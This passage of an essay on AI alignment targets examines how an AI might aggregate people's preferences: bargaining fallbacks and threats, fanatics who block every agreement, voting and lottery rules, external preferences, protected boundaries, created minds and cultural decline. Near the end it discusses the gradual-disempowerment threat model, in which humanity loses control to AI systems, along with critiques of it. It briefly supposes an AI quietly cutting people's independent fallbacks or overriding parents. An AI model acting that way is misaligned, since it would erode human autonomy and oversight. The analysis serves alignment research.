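Ben signs the agreement and ends up with 2, which is what he would have had by staying at home if his home had been safe. Ann's threat works because carrying it out would hurt Ben more than it would hurt her. She never has to touch the house, so an AI that looked only for actual damage would find none. Nash saw that threats undermine a fixed disagreement point and, as Critch notes, wrote about the problem in 1953, three years after proposing his solution.

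When an AI adds up people's scores, the result can depend on the unit chosen for each person's scale. Nash's method also avoids this difficulty. The fallback sets the zero on each person's scale, and the choice of unit doesn't matter. If we double all of Ben's numbers, every product doubles, so the same division still has the largest product.

In the last row of the table, the boundary is protected and nobody threatens anybody, but Ann gets 8 again because she can manage without the well and Ben has very little without it. *Bargaining problems*, a set of notes on the theory, describes somebody in Ben's position as having weak bargaining power. Respecting boundaries rules out extortion but doesn't make people equal, so a designer who wants Ben to get more than 2 has to improve what he has at home.

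Another remedy reduces the damage when talks fail without changing who has the upper hand. To prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, proposes changes to bargaining strategies that leave all parties better off whatever their original strategies were. Suppose Ann and Ben replaced the threat to his home with something less destructive, so that their fallbacks rose from 1 and −5 to 3 and −3. The split would still be 8 and 2, but both would be better off if talks failed. Ann has no reason to refuse, because she keeps her advantage. A protected boundary would help Ben more by removing that advantage, but someone would have to impose it on Ann.

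### People whom no agreement satisfies

Cederborg doubts that billions of people could ever bargain like this. He imagines a man named Gregg, who believes that any powerful AI has a moral duty to punish heretics as severely as it can. Gregg isn't bluffing to get a better deal. He would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. Jeff believes the same, but belongs to a different religion, and each man considers the other a heretic. Compared with a world without the AI, this is how they judge the possibilities:

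| What the AI does | Gregg | Jeff |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes neither of them | Worse | Worse |
| Punishes only Jeff | Better | Worse |
| Punishes only Gregg | Worse | Better |
| Punishes both | Worse | Worse |

No row is better for one man and at least as good for the other, so there is no Pareto improvement, however much good the AI could do for everybody else. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* counts inaction as making somebody worse off too, so an AI that may carry out only Pareto improvements has no permitted option.

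Cederborg applies the same argument to Critch's veil of ignorance. Behind the veil, Gregg doesn't know whether he will be a believer or a heretic. But if he keeps his moral convictions, he still condemns any arrangement that leaves heretics unpunished. If the veil removes his convictions too, the person who agrees isn't Gregg in any sense that matters to Gregg. So there is no fallback that both he and Jeff would have accepted.

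The argument assumes, among other things, that the AI counts Gregg's opinion of how it treats other people as part of how well off he is, and that nothing can compensate him. A commenter who debated this with Cederborg imagined one fanatic, nine heretics and a machine that can make twenty cakes. The fanatic gains one unit of utility for each cake he gets and loses one for each cake a heretic gets. If he gets eleven cakes and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 units and each heretic gains 1, so everybody is better off. The commenter pointed out that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other. Cederborg replied that some people won't accept cake, or anything else, in exchange for letting an unethical AI decide the fate of the world.

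It's hard to say how many such people there are. The commenter mentioned a survey in which more than 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. But ticking a box has no consequences, and many of them might well accept the cake. Cederborg's argument requires only two such people, though, and if one person in a hundred million is as unbending as Gregg, we should expect about eighty among eight billion.

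These convictions also have to survive whatever idealisation the AI applies. Under CEV, for example, Gregg might lose interest in heretics once he knew more. But it would be unwise to rely on this happening to every fanatic. A designer who adjusted the idealisation until every fanatic lost interest would be deciding what people ought to want and presenting it as the result of their own reflection.

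Comparing plans with a world without the AI is a further assumption. The commenter proposed instead comparing each plan with a world in which the AI exists but does nothing. Gregg might regard even an idle AI as a disgrace, so he would have less reason to object to anything it does next. Cederborg answered with a slightly different fanatic, who doesn't consider a machine that never acts to be a moral agent. He thinks the AI becomes unethical only when it acts, so he rejects every action. Both views are coherent, and among billions of people somebody may hold either.

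The remaining assumption, unanimity, is the easiest for a designer to drop. Suppose the AI may change the shared state whenever 99% of people prefer the change to leaving things alone. Gregg and Jeff then lose their veto, and the monument can have its roof. But 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, and the rule would allow the AI to ruin all of them. Unanimity also protected Steve, so without it his zone and his guaranteed minimum have to be limits that no majority can override.

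Cederborg's objection to Critch defeats the claim that everybody would have agreed to respect one another's boundaries, but it doesn't show that a protected home fails as a fallback. Gregg can go home and shut the door whether or not he approves of the arrangement. The AI would have to protect Jeff's home against Gregg's wishes, so its designers would need a justification other than universal consent. A single person who rejects every agreement can also still prevent a bargain among all of humanity and keep everyone at their fallbacks.

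### What each procedure does to the loser

If not everyone has to agree, some people will lose. A designer can compare the remaining procedures by asking what happens to them.

| Procedure | Who is likely to lose | What the loser is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Anyone in a lasting minority | Whatever the majority may not vote on |
| Bargaining backed by a lottery | Anyone whom a hostile person would like to harm | What remains after buying off the most hostile |
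| Adding up rescaled scores | Almost everyone, if one person cares about a single outcome | Whatever the AI excludes from the calculation |
| Property and trade | Anyone with little to sell | What they own, until they have to sell it |
| Equal shares | People with unusual needs or a stake in things nobody can divide | Their share |

Majority voting is the most familiar way to settle what happens in shared spaces, and it is more dangerous with a powerful AI than in ordinary politics. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers any rule that always picks an option that beats every other in a one-to-one vote. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49%. The AI must then hurt them as much as it can, even though the majority barely cares. In a normal country, a majority with such a mild preference wouldn't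 persecute 49% of the population, because that would risk civil war. An AI that could do it without risk or sacrifice would remove that restraint. If Steve's zone and his minimum are not subject to the vote, he keeps those, but the same 51% can still outvote him on every street, park and monument for the rest of his life.

A lottery gives minorities some leverage. People negotiate as though, if the talks failed, one person picked at random would decide everything. A minority of 49% then has a 49% chance of getting its way, so the majority has good reason to compromise. The version of CEV that Cederborg criticises uses this procedure, and it has the same weakness that Ann's threat to Ben showed. Suppose there are 100 people and one of them, Bill, would make everyone else 1,000 units worse off if he won. His 1% chance of winning lowers everyone else's fallback by 10 units. If he wanted to make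 them only 10 units worse off, it would lower their fallbacks by 0.1. The crueller Bill's wishes are, the more the others will give him to abandon them. If the lottery's winner could decide only the shared state, Bill could threaten less harm, though still a good deal.

The AI could try to measure how strongly people care by rescaling everyone's scores to have the same variance, or overall spread, and then adding them up. But this method can let somebody who cares about exactly one outcome outweigh everyone else. Suppose the AI has N possible plans, and Bob scores one of them 1 and all the others 0. The standard deviation of his scores (the square root of their variance) is about 1/√N, so after rescaling to a standard deviation of 1, his favourite beats every other plan by about √N. An ordinary person who likes half the plans and dislikes the other half has rescaled scores of +1 and −1, a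 gap of only 2. If eight billion such people all dislike Bob's favourite, their gaps add up to 16 billion. With 10²² plans to choose from, Bob's gap is 100 billion, so he wins. An AI that could rearrange the world in countless slightly different ways could plausibly have that many plans.

Property and trade avoid the standstill because a sale needs only a buyer and a seller, so Gregg doesn't have to agree. Goldstein and Salib rely on two theorems of welfare economics. Under the first, competitive markets without market failures reach an outcome that nobody can improve on without making somebody worse off. Under the second, a market can reach any such outcome if people start with suitable resources. For a person in danger of losing, the starting resources matter most. If Carol has all the food and Steve has none, no change can help him without taking something from her, so the outcome is already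 efficient. Goldstein and Salib accept that wealth and welfare can diverge, and they would correct this with taxes and transfers set by a democratic government, so Steve's safety again depends partly on winning votes.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi argues that AIs that own property would hesitate to steal everything humans have, because doing so would make all property less secure, including theirs. This is a reason for an AI not to rob Steve, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to sell him food at a price he can afford, or to keep its farms running after he has run out of money.

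The designer could instead divide resources equally. Steve would then have a share of the water however unpopular he was. But people can't divide a monument or a climate, and an equal share may be too little for somebody with a serious illness. Goldstein and Salib oppose dividing the resources of space equally because, when very many people own small pieces of something, anyone who wants to use it has to deal with all of them, and each can hold out for more. They think medium-sized holdings with clear owners usually work best, even if the first to arrive takes them. They also think early advantages fade, and point out that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world market today. This may be true over a century, but Steve could go hungry before those advantages fade.

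### Efficient arrangements that leave people dependent

These procedures all assume the fallback exists before anyone starts negotiating. In March 2026 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that efficient arrangements can gradually weaken it. He is concerned with autonomy, roughly the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when other people act against you. He thinks economists usually ask whether a small change brings a gain, whereas political power depends on what would happen in the worst case.

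In the well example, suppose Ann offers to pipe water to Ben's house, and the new system raises the total from 10 units to 12. Ben takes down his rainwater tank to make room for the pipe. When they next negotiate, Ann's fallback is still 2, but Ben's is −6 because he would have no water. Replacing the 10 in the formula with 12 gives Ann (12 + 2 + 6) / 2 = 10 and leaves Ben with 2. Ben's share has fallen from 5 to 2, even though the total has grown and nobody has threatened anyone or crossed a boundary.

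Ngo's examples are mostly about groups. One is a tax on the value of land, which many economists like because taxing land doesn't reduce how much of it there is. He draws a boundary around a community that uses little money internally. An income tax takes a share of the money that comes in, so the community can pay less by becoming more self-sufficient, but a land tax is due however little comes in, which forces the community to keep earning or leave. A community hub would owe as much as a shop on the same site. Ngo thinks society would lose out, because people who can ignore commercial pressure are unusually free to try new ways of living.

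One reply came from supporters of land taxes, who have traditionally wanted to share the revenue equally. Everybody would then receive enough to pay the tax on a plot of average value, so the community could stay, or at worst move somewhere cheaper. This answers the objection about money but doesn't fully answer the one about autonomy, because the community would depend on a government to keep sending the payments.

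Goldstein and Salib give a more general reason to worry less. If someone who controls a resource holds out for a better deal, everyone else has a reason to invent substitutes, and a democracy can break up a company that becomes too powerful. Almost everyone in a modern city relies on others to live, but most people there can switch grocers. A second supplier could likewise help Ben almost as much as his old tank. If he could switch to another pipe at short notice, his fallback might be 1 instead of −6, and the formula would give him 5.5.

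That protection disappears if one AI runs all the farms, or if several AIs would all stop for the same reason. Steve then needs some way to live without the AIs, such as stored grain, land that people still know how to cultivate and wells that work by hand. Maintaining these takes resources even in years when nothing goes wrong, so an AI that judged its plans by total output would tend to remove them gradually, through cuts that were each reasonable on their own.

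## Preferences about other people

Stored grain and a working well would keep Steve alive if the AIs stopped, but much of what he cares about happens to other people. Suppose his adult daughter, Ann, smokes, and he badly wants her to quit. Her smoking belongs to her protected zone, just as Steve's heresy belongs to his, so an AI could give Steve the final say over it only by taking that say away from Ann.

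Steve's good intentions don't change this. If Ann decides to quit, Steve gets what he wanted without any power over her. That power would matter only if she disagreed with him, and using it then would breach her zone. He can still plead with her or pay for nicotine patches, because those efforts reach her through her senses and leave the decision to her.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preferences" for wishes about what other people do in spaces that are properly theirs. He observes that many theories of what makes the world good are meddling too, because they rank everything that happens, including in private homes. In one of his examples, Jim spends his evenings drunk, watching trashy television, though he would get more pleasure from Mozart. An AI built to make people as happy as possible would have a kind reason to change how Jim spends his evenings.

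So Steve's wishes about Ann shouldn't decide anything inside her home. It is less obvious how an AI should treat wishes like his when it settles the shared state, where nobody has the final say.

### Whether popularity should affect what people get

*Is There a Right to Pornography?*, by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, describes an imaginary community where many people love a woman named Sarah and want her preferences to count double. For example, suppose a town has one spare garden plot. Sarah wants it with a strength of 4, and Tom wants it with a strength of 6. Eight neighbours have no use for the plot, but each has a preference of strength 0.5 about who gets it.

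| What the AI counts | Sarah's total | Tom's total | Who gets the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what Sarah and Tom want for themselves | 4 | 6 | Tom |
| Also the wishes of eight neighbours who love Sarah | 8 | 6 | Sarah |
| Also the wishes of eight neighbours who dislike Tom | 4 | 2 | Sarah |

The neighbours' love doubles Sarah's total, just as a town rule that counted her preferences twice would. Hardly anyone would accept such a rule. Dworkin treats utilitarianism as the aim of satisfying people's preferences as much as possible overall, and argues that it is attractive only because it weighs everyone's preferences equally. It loses that attraction if it counts the neighbours' wishes, whether those wishes come from love or contempt.

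Dworkin also sees a contradiction in counting the wishes of a Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jews. Utilitarianism implies that the Nazi's theory of justice is false and that officials should oppose it, so they can't also have a duty to fulfil it. His remedy is a right that overrides the utilitarian total. Under this right, nobody should get less because other people think he deserves less or care less about him than about somebody else. Leaving out external preferences would also remove the conflict in Sen's example of the prude and the lewd person, who agree only because each has a preference about what the other reads.

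Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, also excludes external preferences, but he finds some of Dworkin's reasons weak. In an earlier book, Dworkin had called including them "double counting". Chang replies that it looks like double counting only if we have already decided that they shouldn't count. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that leaving them out would undercount the people who hold them. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, since the AI in the table counts each neighbour's wish once. Dworkin later explained that he meant "double counting" only as a summary of his argument.

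Chang doesn't find a strict contradiction either. A utilitarian could try to talk the Nazi out of his views and count his wishes in the meantime. But this would turn the utilitarian into a kind of political pollster, who carries out theories because they are popular, even though he believes they are false. Taken strictly, Dworkin's reasoning would also exclude the political wishes of everyone who isn't a utilitarian, including people who want a more equal society for other reasons.

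Dworkin is still right that Tom's chance of getting the plot depends on how his neighbours feel about him and Sarah. That is reason enough for caution in a group-derived AI, which may have to count the wishes of billions of people. Giving the neighbours' wishes a small weight wouldn't solve the problem. If the AI counted them at a tenth of their strength, Sarah would still get the plot once she had 41 admirers. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by saying that no real Nazis hated intensely enough to outweigh the suffering of their victims. Chang replies that with enough Nazis for each victim, their combined hatred would outweigh it.

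### Excluding only malice

The economist John Harsanyi drew a different line between preferences that should count and those that shouldn't. He wanted social policy to follow people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind to choose. This is close to the idealisation in CEV. Harsanyi didn't expect it to remove all cruelty, so he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice as a separate step. He thought our duties to one another rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards Bob could not oblige anyone to help him hurt Steve out of spite. Bob would remain a member of the moral community, but his hostile preferences would not be counted.

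Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, starts from a similar problem. If we look only at how much satisfaction each outcome contains, we can't tell the benefit of feeding a starving person from the benefit of indulging a sadist. Goodin proposes "laundering" preferences, which means refusing to count certain kinds at all. He distinguishes this from rights, which leave the preferences in the calculation but block some of the results. A protected zone works like a right in this respect. It would stop the AI from giving Tom's house to Sarah, but it can't help Tom with the garden plot, which was never in his zone.

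Goodin also thinks people launder some of their own preferences when they decide things together. He cites observers of Thai village meetings, who found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because the community's interests gained importance during the discussion. An AI that worked out each person's preferences separately would lose this effect. But public discussion wouldn't remove what Goodin calls "principled malevolence", and Gregg's belief in punishing heretics would presumably survive it.

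Excluding only malicious preferences has the advantage that affectionate ones still count. But Tom still goes without the plot, because the neighbours who adore Sarah don't wish him harm. Harsanyi at first kept affectionate preferences, but Chang reports that he later adopted Dworkin's view that all external preferences should be excluded.

### What the exclusion leaves out

An AI that strictly excludes preferences about other people ignores Steve's wish for Ann to recover from an illness, just as it ignores Bob's wish for Steve to be punished. Ann usually loses little by this, since the AI still counts her own wish to recover. But if she is severely depressed and no longer cares whether she recovers, the strongest wishes for her recovery belong to her family and friends, and the AI ignores all of them.

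Excluding preferences about other people also excludes concern for justice. Suppose a mine would pollute a river, leaving ten villagers worse off by 5 points each and 200 shareholders better off by 0.3 points each. A thousand people elsewhere think this is unjust, and each objects with a strength of 0.05 points. If the AI counts their objections, the total against the mine is 50 + 50 = 100 and the total in favour is 60. If it leaves them out because the protesters gain nothing themselves, but still counts the shareholders' profits, the total in favour is larger, at 60 to 50.

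A defender of the exclusion could reply that the villagers shouldn't need sympathy from outsiders to keep their water, because an unpopular village would have had no protesters. This is a good reply, but the exclusion doesn't guarantee the water, so the designer has to do that separately.

Dworkin went further and excluded some preferences about a person's own life, such as wanting to consume less so that others can have more, because he regarded them as dependent on external preferences. Chang points out that this rule would, oddly, give an AI a reason to make an ascetic consume more and to stop environmentalists from spending their time on recycling, because the AI would ignore the satisfaction they get from it. Chang would therefore count moral convictions when they guide somebody's own life, such as Carol's wish to recycle, and exclude them only when they concern how others live, such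 as her wish for Steve to recycle.

Even this distinction can be hard to draw in a real person. Someone who objects to pornographic posters on the way to the grocer may dislike the sight of them, disapprove of the people who enjoy them, or both. Dworkin doubts that more information would help, because our ordinary vocabulary for motives isn't precise enough to separate the two. He suggests, among other things, allowing some regulation based on mixed motives, as long as it doesn't do anyone serious damage.

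The line between malice and benevolence is harder to draw because it requires a moral judgement. Bob may sincerely believe that making Steve miserable will save Steve's soul. A woman who wants a swindler sent to prison may be vindictive or fair-minded, and a poor man who wants the rich to have less may be envious or an egalitarian. The philosopher Leonard Nelson held that we have to respect only people's legitimate interests. Harsanyi pointed out in a footnote that Nelson gave no clear criterion for legitimacy, and wrote that a satisfactory theory of it would be a major step forward. An AI that had to tell malice from benevolence in cases like these would need a view about salvation, punishment and equality, but to apply Dworkin's distinction it only has to work out whose life a wish is about.

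### Which facts about others belong to Steve's own life

Some things that happen to other people seem to affect how well Steve's life goes. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) asks when this is so. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting them to be cured. The two never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. On the simplest theory, your life goes better whenever any of your desires comes true, so the stranger's recovery was good for Parfit. He finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

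Another theory, which Parfit calls the Success Theory, counts only desires about your own life. It counts them even if you never learn whether they were fulfilled. If you strongly want people not to deceive you, it is bad for you when they do, even if you always believe them. In one of Parfit's examples, a parent living in exile can't get news of his children. If an avalanche kills one of the children, the parent's life goes no worse on this theory. But if a child can't find work because of the education the parent chose, the parent's life does go worse, because he wanted to be a successful parent and he wasn't one. Parfit argues that it makes no difference if the child's failure comes only after the parent's death, since the parent would never have learned of it anyway.

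Here is how the theory would apply to Steve, with what an AI would have to control to grant his wish in each case.

| What happens without Steve's knowledge | Does it affect how well his life goes? | What the AI would have to control |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger he once pitied recovers | No | The stranger's treatment |
| An avalanche kills his child | No | The mountainside, or where the child goes |
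| His child fails because of how he raised her | Yes, for the worse | The child's career |
| A friend deceives him | Yes, for the worse | What the friend tells him |

Many parents would reject the second row. They might say they want to live the life of somebody whose children are safe, which sounds like a desire about their own life. Parfit anticipates this. When he cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has really changed in Confucius. A Success Theorist should treat the reworded desire the same way. Otherwise anybody could turn any wish about the world into a wish about himself, as Bob could by saying he wants to live the life of a man with no heretics for neighbours.

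The theory doesn't give Steve a larger zone, though. Suppose his greatest hope was to raise a doctor, and his daughter Ann gives up medicine to play in a band. This could make his life go worse, but Ann hasn't wronged him, and an AI that kept her in medicine for his sake would be treating her career as his property. What counts as part of Steve's life matters to an AI that adds up how well people's lives are going, but it doesn't settle who should decide what Ann does.

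### Minds created to hurt Steve

Cederborg describes a way to hurt Steve without crossing his boundary. Bob knew Steve before the AI existed and remembers what Steve loves. Bob has an AI create minds whose fate Steve would care about, perhaps resembling his friends, and then has it torment them. Nobody tells Steve. Bob relies on his own memories, so he needs no access to Steve's thoughts.

None of the measures would detect a violation. No information reaches Steve's interior, so infiltration is zero. A model that assumes Steve's boundary is intact predicts him as well as before, so davidad's test finds no violation either. And nothing crosses the boundary, so Steve's own decision-making has nothing to allow or refuse.

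This is bad for Steve if all his desires count. On the Success Theory, it seems not to be bad for him, as in the avalanche case, unless Bob also deceives him about it. But you can wrong somebody without making his life go worse. Bob seems to have wronged Steve by choosing victims in order to hurt him, though the created minds have a far greater complaint.

A designer should be wary of making the AI act on Steve's complaint alone. If an event hidden from Steve harms him simply because he would hate it, then by the same rule Steve's private heresy harms Bob if Bob would hate it. The AI could favor Steve because his concern is kind, but it would then have to make its own moral judgement about which concerns are kind.

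If the created minds have protected boundaries of their own, the AI can stop Bob from tormenting them without considering Steve at all. This is by far the best solution where it works. People would have to include such minds among those whose boundaries count, and the AI would have to look inside Bob's computer to find them. Carlsmith expects societies to face this conflict as it becomes possible to harm digital minds on personal computers. He compares such harm to child abuse, which people have no right to commit even in their own living rooms.

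Respecting boundaries wouldn't prevent every harm, however. Bob could design a mind that is in agony from its first moment and then leave it alone. Nothing would cross its boundary after that, and we couldn't compare its state with an earlier, undisturbed one because it never had one. Its suffering would come from inside, like the cancer that davidad's watchman wouldn't treat. The AI's designer would need a separate rule about which minds anyone may create.

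Some created minds might have no boundary in Critch's sense. Bob could erase and restart a mind every second, so that it never makes a decision that helps keep it going. If such a mind can't suffer, Steve's distress about it would resemble his distress at somebody burning a copy of his favourite book, and he would have no more claim to control what happens to the mind than to the book. If it can suffer, having a boundary is the wrong test for who needs protection. An AI that relied on that test and ignored external preferences would have no reason to help, because only Steve's wish could have counted in the mind's favour.

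### Friendships and families as living systems

An AI could also ruin Steve's life by quietly preventing him and his oldest friend from reaching each other, while leaving each man's skin and mind intact. In an online discussion of membranes, a commenter proposed that the friendship has its own membrane, as does a romance, a family, a company or a city. People in a group share information and act together to keep the group going, so the group resembles an organism. The commenter compared losing your internet connection to having a stretched membrane cut. Under this proposal, an AI would give a weight to every membrane it could find, with most of the total going to individual people.

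This fits Critch's formulas, which apply at any scale, and it explains what is wrong with isolating Steve. But it causes a problem when a member wants to leave a group. Suppose protecting a person counts as 1 and protecting a group counts as 0.3. Ann wants to move abroad, which would end her marriage, her band, a small business and a football team. Together the four groups count as 1.2, which is more than Ann's 1, so the AI has a reason to stop her from moving. The commenter recognised that membranes sometimes dissolve without any of the people seeing it as a failure, but Ann's husband may well see the end of the marriage as one. His wish for her to stay is an external preference, and protecting the marriage's boundary would give that preference weight it didn't have before.

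Giving each group a smaller weight would only increase the number of groups needed to keep her from leaving. A safer rule is that a group's boundary protects it from outsiders but not from its own members. Under this rule, the AI may not stop two friends from talking if both want to, but either friend can stop at any time. This gives up most of the original idea, because the protection now depends on what each friend chooses, and the friendship has no claim beyond those of the two friends.

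Protecting a family from outsiders can also hide the harm one member does to another. Carlsmith notes that when people think an outsider may cross a boundary such as a home or a national border, the reason is often to stop a violation inside it. By the same principle, an AI could enter a home to stop a beating, but not just to improve a marriage.

### Who decides for a child

An objective has to give weight to other people's preferences about a child. At six, Ann can't live alone, so the right to leave doesn't protect her. She also can't judge whether to have her appendix out, and if the objective gave no weight to Steve's wishes about her, only the AI could decide for her.

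Ann's body can stay in her own zone, not Steve's, while her parents make certain decisions for her, just as a trustee manages someone else's money. On this view, Steve may insist on the operation because she needs it, but he may not have one of her kidneys removed for his own use. His power also shrinks as she becomes able to decide for herself. Measuring her boundary would not show when each change should happen, so the designer would have to rely on legal ages or some test of what she understands.

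The parent's own ambitions make this harder. Steve's desire to be a successful parent is about his own life, but he can easily confuse success with having a daughter who shares his religion. Carlsmith says people disagree about how much of a child's life a parent should control, though he thinks abuse is clearly out of bounds. If Ann's mother belongs to another religion, an AI can't treat both parents' wishes about how to raise Ann as decisive. It could leave the parents to work it out, as most societies do.

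An AI could also go wrong by caring too much about the child. A very capable AI could probably find something to improve in nearly every parent's decisions, from bedtime to the choice of school. If it stepped in whenever it expected a better result for the child, it would soon be making most parenting decisions itself. A workable rule would let it intervene to stop beatings and starvation but require it to tolerate a lot of mediocre parenting, including some that it predicts will leave the child worse off.

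### Three ways to treat these preferences

The simplest option is to ignore every preference about other people. The AI then only has to work out whom a wish concerns, and Tom gets his garden plot. But this option also ignores the wishes of the protesters against the mine and of a depressed patient's family. It leaves a young child with nobody to decide for her. Minds that suffer but have no boundaries are protected only by whatever other rules the designer has remembered to write.

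If the AI ignored only hostile preferences, it would still count those of the family, the protesters, and the neighbours who adore Sarah. Sarah would then get the plot instead of Tom because she is more popular. Once people knew the rule, anyone who wanted to hurt Steve would also have a reason to present that wish as concern for him. The AI would have to judge whether the concern was sincere and, if so, whether acting on it would be kind.

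The remaining option is to count a preference about somebody only if that person agrees. Ann could allow Steve's wishes about her health to count if she becomes too ill to decide, and she could withdraw her permission while she is well. For decisions about one competent adult, this works better than the other two options, although Ann might agree only because she depends on Steve's money.

Requiring a person's agreement before counting other people's wishes about them fails when people compete for something. Sarah will gladly agree to let her admirers' wishes count, but Tom loses out as a result. If the AI also needs Tom's agreement, he has a veto, as does anyone else who stands to lose from another person's popularity. A designer could avoid this by ignoring preferences about other people whenever the AI divides something scarce, and asking for agreement only when a wish concerns one person's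 care. Young children and newly created minds can't give that agreement, so somebody would still have to decide who may act for them and when that authority ends.

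## Preferences about culture and the long-term future

To ask people whether Steve's wishes about them may count, an AI must be able to tell whom those wishes concern. Steve wants his great-grandchildren to speak the language of the valley where he grew up. Most of the people who would have to speak it with them are strangers to him, and some don't exist yet.

### Goods that people can only enjoy together

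Steve can keep speaking the language no matter what anyone else does, but if nobody answers him, he loses nearly everything he values in it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz discussed goods of this kind in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that living in a tolerant or cultured society may be very good for you, but you have no right to it, because one person's interest can't justify placing duties on almost everyone else.

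Two years later, Denise Réaume considered whether a person could enjoy such goods alone. Street lighting benefits a whole street, but a resident who lived there alone would still enjoy it. Nobody can enjoy a party alone, so she called goods like it "participatory" and concluded that only a group could have a right to them.

To have the final say over whether the language survives, Steve would need the final say over what hundreds of other people speak at dinner. Bob, who would like the valley to switch to English, would need the same power over them. Both men can have the freedom to speak as they like and to teach anyone willing to learn. Those freedoms protect a language from persecution, but most people who stop using a language do so because another has become more convenient.

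### How a custom can disappear although nobody interferes

Suppose a hundred families in the valley meet every week to sing in the old language. The evening is worth 0.1 points to each family for every family that comes, so it is worth 10 points to each when everyone is there. If we number the families by how much they enjoy staying in, an evening at home is worth 0.08 points to family 1, 0.16 to family 2, and so on up to 8 for family 100. Every family therefore prefers the singing to staying home, and everybody goes.

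Then an AI starts making films to each family's taste, and an evening at home becomes worth 0.11 points to family 1, 0.22 to family 2, and so on up to 11 for family 100. Each week, a family goes out only if the previous week's singing was worth at least as much as an evening at home.

| Week | Families singing | What the evening is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 90 | 9 |
| 2 | 81 | 8.1 |
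| 10 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

Only ten families would rather watch a film than sing with the whole valley. But when they leave, the singing gets slightly worse for everyone else, so nine more families leave the next week. By week 30 nobody sings, and the other ninety families are worse off than before the AI made its first film. The valley's total has fallen from 1,000 points to about 556.

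Nobody has crossed anyone's boundary. Each family did what was best for it given what the others were doing, and the AI did only what each family asked. Infiltration is zero because the films reach people through their eyes and ears.

The families could have prevented this by compensating the ten that left first. Those ten gained only about 5 points in total by staying home, so slightly more than that would have been enough to keep them coming. An AI could help by telling everyone in the valley in week 1 where their choices were leading. But an agreement like this is much easier for a hundred neighbours to make than for three million speakers of a language in several countries. Anyone who expects compensation also has a reason to threaten to leave.

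### Whether humanity could lose control in the same way

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that a whole civilisation could drift like this. They first circulated the argument in January 2025. Jan Kulveit is the person who told Critch that his idea of boundaries was an old one, and co-author Nora Ammann now runs Safeguarded AI.

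Kulveit and colleagues observe that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them, as companies depend on workers and states on taxpayers. If AI does the work, that dependence disappears, and more deliberate kinds of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, may weaken too. Culture also loses a safeguard, because customs that left their followers unable to work or raise children used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep such customs going. Losses in one area make the others worse. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, who then can't easily protect their wages. They conclude that making each AI do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

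One critic thinks the economic step fails. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, argues that if people stop earning wages, the income goes to the people who own the machines. Those owners would still decide which culture sells, even if AI produced all of it. If some people let AI-made entertainment ruin their lives, others would see the results and copy somebody who was doing better. The critic accepts that ownership could become extremely concentrated, and sees the main dangers as that and misaligned AI. The critic guesses that all humans losing power even though AI is technically aligned is about a tenth as likely as either. Even if human owners keep control, Steve could still lose his influence if he owns nothing.

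Goldstein and Salib's answer for people in his position is that voters don't want to starve, so a democracy would tax AI and share out the money, and people with money would remain the main customers for what AI produces. They also think the argument about taxes misuses research on oil states. A government can ignore its citizens if its income comes from abroad and it needs only a few of them to collect it, but one that taxes AI systems owned by its citizens still needs those citizens to pay. This works best if many people own the AI. If one company owns it all, Goldstein and Salib expect voters to take the company's wealth or regulate it heavily, which assumes that voters would still control the police and the army.

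In the valley, every departure led to another. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only this kind of feedback, which makes things worse, and leave out people who notice what is happening and fight it. Parents in the valley might read about dying languages in week 3 and open a school. People also act on what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause it to fail by all withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore thinks that people expecting very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives. This makes a quiet decline less likely, but he doesn't claim that the conflict would end well.

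A popular remedy is to give everyone a personal AI that represents their interests. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, argues that companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones. Companies now rely on human brains, so a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. In future, a person might have to use a cheap model to argue with a company's expensive one. The company's AIs would also work as a team, while those representing individuals would have different aims. The essay still favours personal representatives, but argues that people would also need something like a state that exists to empower them.

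The same essay briefly notes that economic answers ignore where people's preferences come from, a point that matters more for culture. Critch observes that beliefs and preferences flow between people largely uncontrolled. Rules such as Bayes' theorem describe how evidence should change beliefs, but we have no comparable rules for preferences. He doesn't regard the flow as a defect, since people who come to want the same things find it easier to cooperate. He hopes that studying how the cells of an embryo open and close channels to one another will show when people should let others change what they want. So far this is only a hope, and an AI couldn't apply it as a rule.

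A small calculation shows why the source of preferences matters. Suppose the valley's average liking for its own songs starts at 10. Each year, nine-tenths of what shapes people's taste comes from their neighbours, and one-tenth comes from AI-made songs in a global style, which pull it towards 0. The average falls by 10% a year, so it is below 5 after seven years and below 1 after twenty-two. By then, even if the valley's people have plenty of money and complete freedom to choose their music, they will choose the global style. But if the AI makes more of whatever the valley already likes, the average doesn't move. Customers do control culture in this second case, but it would be misleading to say so in the first, and an AI company may not know which case it is in.

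### Giving the valley a boundary of its own

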